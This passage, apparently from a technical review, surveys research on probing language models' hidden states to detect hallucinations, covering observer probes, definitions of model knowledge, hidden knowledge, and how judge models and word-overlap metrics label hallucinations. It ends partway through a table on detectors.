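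The pooled figures also somewhat overstate the probes' performance. The share of unsupported responses varied from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B, and from 17.8% to 64.3% between types of task, so a probe could raise its pooled score by recognising the task or which model wrote the response. When Rathmayr and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each model that wrote responses and averaged the results, the 14B probe's score fell from 0.894 to 0.857. Averaging over task types gave 0.859. Comparing only responses of similar length still gave 0.881, so response length explains little of the result.

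The probe worked on text from models that were not in its training data. Leaving out one of the six models changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.02. This makes the method practical for commercial models whose hidden states are inaccessible, and shows that the evidence of poor support is in the text.

### What an observer can detect

An observer can judge whether a response is faithful to a passage by comparing the two texts. If the passage gives the year as 1987 and the response gives it as 1978, any reader can notice the discrepancy. The model that wrote the response could notice it in the same way. A probe on that model's hidden states could therefore detect unsupported claims even if the model has no special access to how it produced them.

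Testing whether the writer's hidden states contain anything extra requires comparing a probe on the writer with a probe on an observer, using the same responses and labels. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run this comparison. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) ran it on a small scale in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. They trained classifiers on Mistral 7B's answers from RAGTruth to find the first token of each unsupported passage, using the hidden states of either Mistral or SmolLM2, an observer with only 1.7 billion parameters.

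Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens were such starting points, so Gupta and Buscaldi used the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarises how the share of flagged tokens that are real starting points changes as the detector finds more of those points. Guessing would score 0.005. The BiLSTM in the table is a network that reads the sequence of hidden states in both directions, and the CRF rules out impossible label sequences.

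| Classifier | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2 as observer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The observer did better with three classifiers and worse with two. The differences are small and come from a single training run with 57 positive examples, so they don't support the claim in the title that observers see more clearly. But such small differences make it doubtful that Mistral's hidden states have a large advantage. In other tests, observers such as Gemma 2 2B detected SmolLM2's errors better than probes on SmolLM2 itself, but Gupta and Buscaldi acknowledge that those observers were more capable models.

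Obeso and colleagues found that detectors of factual errors worked nearly as well on other models' answers, even though factual correctness should be harder for an observer to judge, since it has no passage to consult and must rely on what it learned in training. When they applied each of their five adapter-based detectors to answers from the other four models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the detector's own model. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's answers, and smaller models' errors were easier for all detectors to identify. Both patterns would make sense if a detector compares a claim with what its own model has learned, regardless of which model made the claim. The larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage.

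A probe that detects a model's errors is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has self-knowledge, meaning information about its own reliability that another reader of the same text would lack. The observer results don't rule out such knowledge either, because a model's hidden states might reveal that it was guessing even when the wording does not. Showing this would require a probe on the model that wrote the answers to clearly outperform a probe on an equally capable observer, with the same answers, labels and training data.

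## Whether the model knows the fact

A probe can detect a model's errors without showing whether the model has learned the relevant fact. To probe for knowledge, a researcher first has to decide which facts the model knows, and the usual ways of deciding often give different results.

### Four definitions of "known"

Suppose a researcher asks a model who directed *The Glass Orchard*, an invented film by an invented director, Marta Lindqvist. In ten samples, the model answers "Lindqvist" three times, "Berg" four times and three other names once each. With greedy decoding, it answers "Berg".

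Many studies count a fact as known if the model's greedy answer is correct. This takes only one answer per question, but greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so it can miss the most probable full answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used the share of correct answers among samples drawn at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliably a score computed from the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) labelled the entity instead of the fact. A film counts as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model gets all of them wrong.

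| Definition | What the researcher checks | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | Whether it is correct | Unknown |
| Share of correct samples | Three of ten are correct | 0.3 |
| Ranking | How many pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the right order | 0.75 |
| Familiarity with the entity | Whether the model gets other facts about the film right | Known, if it gets two right |

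The ranking score is high because each wrong answer counts once, however often the model gives it. The four different wrong answers make four pairs with "Lindqvist". If the researcher ranks the answers by frequency, "Lindqvist" ranks above the three names that appeared once and below only "Berg". Losing that one pair lowers the ranking score by just a quarter, even though "Berg" is the model's greedy answer.

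The familiarity definition gives every question about a film the same label, while the other three definitions label each question separately. If the model knows the film's year and language, the familiarity label is "known" even for the question about its director.

### Predicting whether the model can answer

Kadavath and colleagues finetuned models of up to 52 billion parameters, with an added classification head, to predict from a question alone what share of their own answers would be correct. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". If 30% of a model's answers to a question are correct, the ideal prediction is 0.3. The method is close to probing, but finetuning can also change the hidden states.

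The models predicted P(IK) well on questions like those they had trained on. After training on trivia alone, they also predicted, to some extent, which arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems they would solve, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match the actual success rates. The models may have succeeded partly by recognising questions that are hard for any model.

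P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a text relevant to the question, although the training questions came without such texts. A model that reads a review naming Lindqvist as the director will probably give her name nearly every time, even if it has never encountered the film before. P(IK) therefore measures whether the model can answer in a particular context. To study what a model learned in training, researchers use closed-book questions, which come without supporting text.

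Answerability, which Slobodkin and colleagues studied in 2023, is a separate label for whether a passage contains the answer to a question. If a review of *The Glass Orchard* lists the actors but not the director, the question of who directed it is unanswerable from the review, even for a model that has learned the director's name elsewhere. An annotator can determine this by reading the question and the passage, so the label is the same for every model, more like a grammar label than a knowledge label. A probe that predicts answerability is evidence that the model has compared the question with the passage, but not that it has learned the fact.

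Semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement among sampled answers, needs no reference answer at all. The researcher puts answers with the same meaning into one group, so "Berg" and "The director was Berg" belong together, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. The groups in the example have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.42. Ten different answers would give 2.30, and ten identical answers would give 0.

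In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, so the detector doesn't have to sample many answers each time someone uses it. This training doesn't use reference answers, so errors in them can't affect the probe. However, a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten has an entropy of 0 whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Recognising an entity

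Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions in hidden states that indicate whether a model recognises an entity. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that other researchers had already trained on the hidden states of Gemma 2 without any labels. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state *x* as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

There are many more directions than numbers in the hidden state, but training pushes most of the weights *a* to zero for any given input. A direction is active when its weight is above zero, and the inputs that activate it often have something in common that people can recognise.

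Ferrando and colleagues used the labels only to choose among these directions. They had the models complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, sorted the entities into known and unknown, and dropped those in between. They then stored the hidden state at the last token of each name. They scored each direction by subtracting the share of known entities that activated it from the share of unknown entities that did. A direction active on 80% of the unknown entities and 5% of the known ones would score 0.75. They chose the direction whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, and found a direction for known entities in the same way.

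The best directions were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction for unknown entities was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the invented title "20 Angry Men", while the one for known entities was active on the real versions. The researchers also ran the models on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the directions for unknown entities were active more often and those for known entities less often.

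To test whether the model uses these directions, they turned to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines a question because it lacks the information. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and changed the hidden states at the end of the name and the end of the prompt:

new x = x + αd

Adding the direction for unknown entities made the model refuse nearly every question, and could make it refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the direction for known entities reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. These were large changes, because the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. But the researchers also greatly reduced refusals without adding a vector, by adjusting the model's weights so that no layer could write along the direction for unknown entities. The effects were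 similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. When the model completes a sentence about a song, certain attention heads move information from the song's title to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to the titles of songs the model knows. Adding the direction for unknown entities reduced this attention even when the model knew the song, and adding the direction for known entities increased it. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. The directions had a smaller effect here, shifting the answer only somewhat.

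These interventions are good evidence that Gemma 2 uses a signal of whether it recognises a name, but they do not show that the signal distinguishes between facts about the same entity. For example, a model that recognises *The Glass Orchard* may still name the wrong director.

A separate search by Ferrando and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model knows individual facts. They removed the questions that a chat model refused and looked for directions that were more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. The best direction in the chat version of Gemma 2B predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The direction plausibly signals uncertainty, but it is much less accurate than the best probes on finished answers.

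### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues asked whether models know more than their answers reveal. Their measure of knowledge for one question *q* is

K = (number of pairs with S(q, right) > S(q, wrong)) / (number of pairs)

where *S* is any score for a candidate answer that is computed from the model. This resembles an AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge, by their definition, if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

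The study compared a linear probe with three external scores. The first was the model's probability of generating the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for length. The third, P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues and is the probability the model assigns to "correct" when prompted to judge a proposed answer.

One real example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows the scores for six candidate answers with Gemma 2 9B.

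| Answer | Correct | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By this measure, the probe shows that the model has perfect knowledge of a fact it would almost always get wrong. But the probe scores all six answers below 0.5, the usual cut-off, so a detector using that cut-off would reject them all, including the two correct ones. Ranking the answers to one question is easier than deciding whether a single answer is true.

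The full experiment used about 1,700 questions asking for a spouse, author, record label or manufacturer, which are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, added the reference answer if it was not among them, and used a judge model to label the sampled answers.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used that correct answer and an incorrect one sampled at a high temperature. Taking both answers from the same question keeps the probe from merely learning to recognise difficult questions.

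The probe gave a higher average *K* than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. P(True) was always the best external score. The average relative gap between it and the probe was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The gap was much smaller for Llama than for the other two models, so much of what the probe found in Llama could also be found by asking the model about each answer in turn.

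For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A random ranking could also do this, but rarely when there are many candidates, and the counts in the paper suggest that a typical question about a spouse drew well over a hundred different answers.

The probe may also have partly learned to prefer answers written in the dataset's style, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The correct answers in its training data all matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the model generated the incorrect ones at a high temperature. The added reference answers also had the dataset's wording. Adding reference answers from other questions as wrong candidates would test this explanation, because they have the same style but are false.

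The practical gain was modest. The answer with the highest probe score among the 1,000 samples was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 22.3% for the most probable answer. Adding the reference answer to the candidates when it was missing raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already having the answer.

### Hidden knowledge and learning from labels

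Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options, so a model cannot fail merely because it never produces that answer. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a linear probe to predict the right option from the hidden state just before the model chooses one, and compared the probe's accuracy with the model's. The table shows some of the results, with the model's accuracy in per cent and the probe's gain in percentage points.

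| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| MMLU (science and engineering) | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| MMLU (social sciences) | 78.8 | +0.2 | 74.0 | −0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |

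Park and colleagues conclude that models encode answers they fail to use. But the gap between the probe and the model's own answers nearly disappears on most of the benchmarks that test factual knowledge, where hidden facts should show up. The gap is largest where a probe can learn an answering policy from the labels. About half of the BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, and the probe in 38–51%. A probe trained on these questions can learn that "undetermined" is often right without detecting any fact that the model failed to express.

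Park and colleagues also shifted the hidden states to make the model's choice follow the probe, and report that this made the answers more accurate. The improvement shows that the model can use the probe's information when it answers, but some of that information may have come from the labels used to train the probe.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had already questioned whether a probe's advantage over a model's answers means that the model knows more than it says. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes/no questions (BoolQ), science questions with two options (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

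| Dataset | GPT2-XL, own answer | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, own answer | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

They then examined how confident the model and the probe were when they disagreed. If the model concealed what it knew, there should be many cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Only CREAK had a substantial number of these cases, and the models' own answers on that dataset were close to guessing, perhaps because of a poor prompt. The probe also made many errors on CREAK.

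Elsewhere, disagreements mostly occurred when either the model or the probe was uncertain. For example, a model might give a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 while the probe gives the right one 0.55, a pattern Liu and colleagues call confabulation. The probe is counted as correct, but it only slightly favors the right answer. It is better calibrated than the model, because its confidence is closer to how often it is right.

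In other cases, the model was confident and right where the probe was unsure. A weighted average of the two raised accuracy on SciQ to 90.5% for GPT-J, higher than either one alone. The probe therefore did not capture all the information behind the model's answers.

Calibration cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' main result. Their measure depends only on the ranking of answers to the same question, and making the scores more or less confident doesn't change that ranking. So the probe must have contained better information about which answer was right.

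Liu and colleagues also finetuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, which gave the model's own answers the same advantage a probe gets from training. The finetuned model's answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. This comparison is more relevant to Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they trained their probe on 2,000 labelled questions but used none for the external scores. Finetuning the model to judge answers with the same 2,000 questions would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

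The evidence supports hidden knowledge only in a limited sense. For some obscure facts, a model's hidden states help separate right answers from wrong ones better than its ordinary output does. This evidence does not show that the model has already selected an answer internally but fails to output it.

### Errors that resemble recall

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but the model's training data probably contains many texts that mention him and Chicago together. If the model completes the same sentence about an unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it has no such association to draw on. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suspected that hidden states reveal only the second kind of error.

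They labelled the errors with an intervention:

1. Have the model complete sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth with greedy decoding.
2. Compare each answer with the reference answer, using a judge model where the two do not match exactly.
3. Run each prompt again while blocking attention from later tokens to the person's name, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.
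4. Call an error associated if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

The measure of change in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the original probabilities *P*, the new probabilities *Q* and their average *M*,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL(P ‖ M) is the average of ln(P/M) over the possible next tokens, weighted by *P*. The result is 0 if blocking the name doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. In the example, "Chicago" should become much less probable when the name "Barack Obama" is blocked, whereas "Portland" should depend less on "Brenda Johnston".

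LLaMA 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. The table shows AUROC for LLaMA. The last row comes from a separate test of how well the meanings of five sampled answers to the same prompt agreed.

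| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The contrast was similar for Mistral 7B, where AUROC on the first five signals ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and from 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Orgad and colleagues also found, without any intervention, that their probes were weak at identifying questions on which a model repeats the same mistake.

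Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, regardless of the answer's truth. In LLaMA's middle layers, the hidden states at the names were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. Near the top of the network, associated errors overlapped with correct answers, while unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

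Some of this contrast follows from how the errors were labelled. The cut-off is the average change for correct answers, so every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, and every unassociated error depends on it less. Any signal of that dependence will therefore separate unassociated errors from correct answers fairly well, and associated errors less well. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their attention results unsurprising, and cite interventions on the hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt as independent support.

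The state at the end of the prompt is only partly independent evidence, since it depends on the same attention that the labels measure. The states at the name are better evidence because the model computes them before later tokens attend to the name. Page views are better still because they come from outside the model. For the people with the fewest page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For those with the most, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were correct. Associated errors therefore resemble correct answers in being more common for people with more page views.

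An AUROC of 0.69 is also clearly above chance, so the hidden states still contain some information about associated errors. That probe used the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the answer. Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the exact-answer token, where a probe might detect more of these errors.

Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, so a detector that missed all of them could still score well on the whole dataset. But associated errors made up nearly three in ten of the errors about the most viewed people. If users mostly ask about well-known people, such a detector will miss a larger share of errors in practice than its test score suggests.

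Cheang and colleagues also finetuned the models to decline questions they would get wrong. They trained one version of LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and another to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated errors. They also trained both versions to keep answering 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often each version refused new questions.

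| Training errors | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | Not stated |

The version trained on unassociated errors refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it could not distinguish the two. It had evidently learned to decline questions about people it did not recognise, the distinction Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma. Training directly on associated errors barely helped, with a refusal rate of 33%.

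### Errors despite known facts

A model may also answer a question wrongly even when it can state the facts needed to answer it correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that fits only one. For example, "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The researchers also asked the model separately about that fact for each scientist.

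The table shows five of the eight combinations of model and setting. The last column gives the share of all errors that the model made despite answering both separate questions correctly.

| Model and setting | Error rate | Both facts right | Errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 36.3% |
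| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 55.1% |

Across all eight combinations, the last column ranged from 36% to 80%. A model that nearly always gets both facts right will make most of its errors on questions for which it has both, even if knowledge helps a great deal, so a high figure does not show that knowledge makes little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking was still wrong on 19.0% of the questions for which it had both facts, about half its error rate of 39.7% on the others.

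When the researchers put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, no error rate exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations had no errors. The models could therefore compare two descriptions, but did not always retrieve the decisive fact when given only the names. In these cases, the model states the fact when asked directly, so a probe isn't needed to show that the model knows it.

Hu and colleagues also tried to detect Llama 3.1 8B's errors on these questions. A probe of Azaria and Mitchell's design reached an AUROC of 0.657 on all questions and 0.671 on those where the model had both facts. Semantic entropy reached 0.528 and 0.518, close to guessing, because the model often gave the same wrong answer each time. A verifier that could read the scientists' profiles reached 0.987 on all questions. A detector that checked only whether the model knew each fact would miss the many errors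 in which the model knows the facts but fails to apply them.

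## How hallucination labels are made and where they go wrong

To train or test a probe on a model's own answers, researchers need a label for each answer, and there are often thousands. Checking them all by hand usually takes too much work, so most researchers automatically compare the answers with the reference answers in a dataset. The probe learns from any mistakes in these labels, and researchers then measure how well it works using labels of the same kind. As a result, a probe may get a low AUROC because the labels are wrong, or a high one because it has learned to predict the labeller's mistakes.

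### Word overlap, entailment, judges and people

Suppose a researcher asks a model who directed *The Glass Orchard*, a film invented for this example, and it answers "Marta Lindqvist directed The Glass Orchard, which she shot in Norway in 2009". The reference answer is "Marta Lindqvist", and everything the model added is true.

The cheapest way to label this answer is to count shared words. ROUGE-L, a measure from 2004 for evaluating summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, and computes

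ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in the shared series) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The shared series, "Marta Lindqvist", is two words long. The answer has 13 words and the reference has two, so the score is 4/15, or 0.27. This is below a common cut-off of 0.3, so the answer counts as hallucinated. The wrong answer "Marta Berg" shares one word with the reference and scores 2/4, or 0.5, so it counts as correct.

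Answer length accounts for much of this. Even an answer that contains the whole reference can score at most 2*r*/(*n* + *r*), where *r* is the number of words in the reference and *n* the number in the answer. An answer more than 5.7 times as long as the reference therefore always scores below 0.3, as when the reference has two words and the answer has twelve.

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Ravichander and colleagues used this task in their experiments on tense. To label an answer, the researcher enters the reference as the premise and the answer as the conclusion. The name "Marta Lindqvist" implies nothing about Norway, so the probability should be low. A judge model receives the question, the reference and the answer, and its label depends on its instructions. A person can look up the director, the country and the year.

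| Label source | What it checks | Label for the example |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 | Shared words | Hallucinated |
| Entailment model | Whether the reference implies the whole answer | Hallucinated |
| Judge told to accept only what the reference supports | Support for each claim | Hallucinated |
| Judge told to flag contradictions and false details | Reference and its own knowledge | Correct, if it doesn't mistake a true detail for a false one |
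| Person with a search engine | Reference and outside sources | Correct |

If Lindqvist had really shot the film in 2008, the person's label would change to "hallucinated". The first three labels would stay the same, and the remaining judge would catch the error only if it had the correct date.

Studies of hallucination detectors differ in which of these sources they use. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules in several papers from 2024. Some required a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.5 and others a score above 0.3, and one also reported results with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between numerical representations of the answer and the reference. For sentence-length answers, the best-known paper on semantic entropy asked GPT-4 whether the two meant the same. Two papers can therefore report AUROCs on the same dataset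 that measure agreement with different labels.

### Two criteria for a hallucination

The disagreement in the example is not only about accuracy. The label sources apply two different criteria, which Valjakka and colleagues state formally. Let *a* be an answer, *R* the set of reference answers and *c* a single claim. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. A label of 1 means "hallucinated". The criterion of faithfulness to the reference is

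y_faith(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise

The criterion of factual correctness is

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific, verifiable and false, and 0 otherwise

When the reference neither supports nor contradicts a claim, faithfulness rules the claim out, but factual correctness rules it out only if it is false. The two criteria therefore disagree when such a claim is true, which is common.

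| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Lindqvist | 0 | 0 |
| Marta Lindqvist, who shot it in Norway (true) | 1 | 0 |
| Marta Lindqvist, who shot it in Peru (false) | 1 | 1 |
| Johan Berg | 1 | 1 |

Faithfulness is a sensible criterion when the reference is a full passage and the model is supposed to stick to it, as in the retrieval systems that Rathmayr and colleagues studied. But almost any full sentence goes beyond a two-word reference, so a benchmark that measures factual errors by faithfulness to short references will count many correct answers as hallucinations.

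### A test against 900 human labels

To find out how often this happens, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered every question, and one annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. The annotator checked each specific claim against the reference first, then used Wikipedia or a web search if the reference did not settle it. The annotator could also use AI tools, but could not base a label on them alone.

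A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and gave the same label in 271 cases, or 90.3%. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned the two labels at random, but kept using each label as often as before. For the two annotators, κ was 0.808. It was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690, but this figure is imprecise because it is based on only 99 answers.

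Seven judge models then labelled the same answers. One instruction defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference does not support, which is the faithfulness criterion. Under this instruction, GPT-5.4 labelled Mistral's 300 answers as follows.

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human: hallucinated | 153 | 0 |
| Human: correct | 144 | 3 |

The judge missed no hallucination but flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers. The observed agreement is (153 + 3)/300, or 0.52. The human labels mark 51% of the answers as hallucinated and the judge's labels 99%, so the chance agreement is 0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.5098. This gives

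κ = (0.52 − 0.5098) / (1 − 0.5098) = 0.021

The judge's labels are almost useless as a measure of factual correctness, even though the judge, GPT-5.4, was one of the two strongest in the study. It seems to have followed the instruction literally.

Under another instruction, the judges were to count information missing from the reference as a hallucination only if it was false. GPT-5.4 then flagged 40 correct answers and missed 17 hallucinations, so the observed agreement rose to 243/300, or 0.81. It marked 176 answers as hallucinated, which gives a chance agreement of 0.5017 and a κ of 0.619.

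The table shows the results for all seven judges on Mistral's answers. A false positive is a correct answer that the judge labels as hallucinated, and a false negative is a hallucination that it misses.

| Judge | Faithfulness: false positives / negatives | κ | Correctness: false positives / negatives | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 / 0 | 0.021 | 40 / 17 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5 mini | 117 / 2 | 0.194 | 32 / 24 | 0.626 |
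| GPT-5 nano | 72 / 19 | 0.389 | 23 / 37 | 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 / 18 | 0.693 | 24 / 20 | 0.706 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60 / 33 | 0.378 | 15 / 61 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89 / 28 | 0.213 | 34 / 52 | 0.428 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65 / 43 | 0.278 | 2 / 117 | 0.218 |

Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, apparently because it was already applying the faithfulness instruction loosely. Llama 3 8B overcorrected and missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations, even though all seven judges had passed a test of the correctness instruction on six simple cases. No judge reached the level of agreement between the two people.

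The correctness instruction was also longer and contained a decision tree, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 mini label all 900 answers with a short and a structured version of each instruction. With the faithfulness instruction, κ was 0.409 for the short version and 0.305 for the structured one. With the correctness instruction, it was 0.714 for the short version and 0.739 for the structured one. The criterion mattered more than the format. In another test, they removed the additional details from answers and applied the faithfulness criterion again. The share of correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

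The correctness instruction closely follows the annotators' rules, so it unsurprisingly agrees better with their labels. The experiment shows that changing a judge's criterion can drastically change its labels, but it doesn't show that factual correctness is always the better criterion. The study has no human labels for faithfulness, and GPT-5.4's 144 "errors" might be quite accurate by that criterion.

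Like the strictest judge, the entailment model tended to label correct answers as hallucinations. It flagged 138 correct answers from Mistral and missed two hallucinations, for a κ of 0.049. ROUGE-L, with a cut-off chosen on other answers from the same model, tended to miss hallucinations instead. It missed 81 and flagged 12 correct answers, for a κ of 0.385. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves, had a κ of 0.394.

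These results differ from the earlier example, in which ROUGE-L was too strict, because of the cut-off. The cut-off that agreed best with the human labels was between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the model, whereas the detector papers used 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.03, an answer passes if it shares almost any word with the reference. No cut-off works well, because a true 40-word answer can score lower than a false two-word answer.

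Long answers were harder for every kind of judge. The three best judges with the correctness instruction disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. More than a quarter of the 900 answers were cut off by a length limit. Labels for the long answers that chat users often receive are therefore likely to be worse than the overall figures suggest.

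### Detectors under two sets of labels

Changing the labels can change which detectors seem to work. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors in *The Illusion of Progress*, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. They first used labels from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3, then labels from GPT-4o mini acting as a judge.

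Three of the six detectors measure uncertainty: perplexity, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy, which averages the uncertainty over the tokens of sampled answers. The other three use hidden states but no labels, so none of the six is a trained probe. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ, while LogDet and eRank measure how widely the hidden states of one answer spread out. The table shows the average AUROC over the three datasets, without worked examples in the prompt. The last row shows the result of using only the number of tokens in the answer.

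| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
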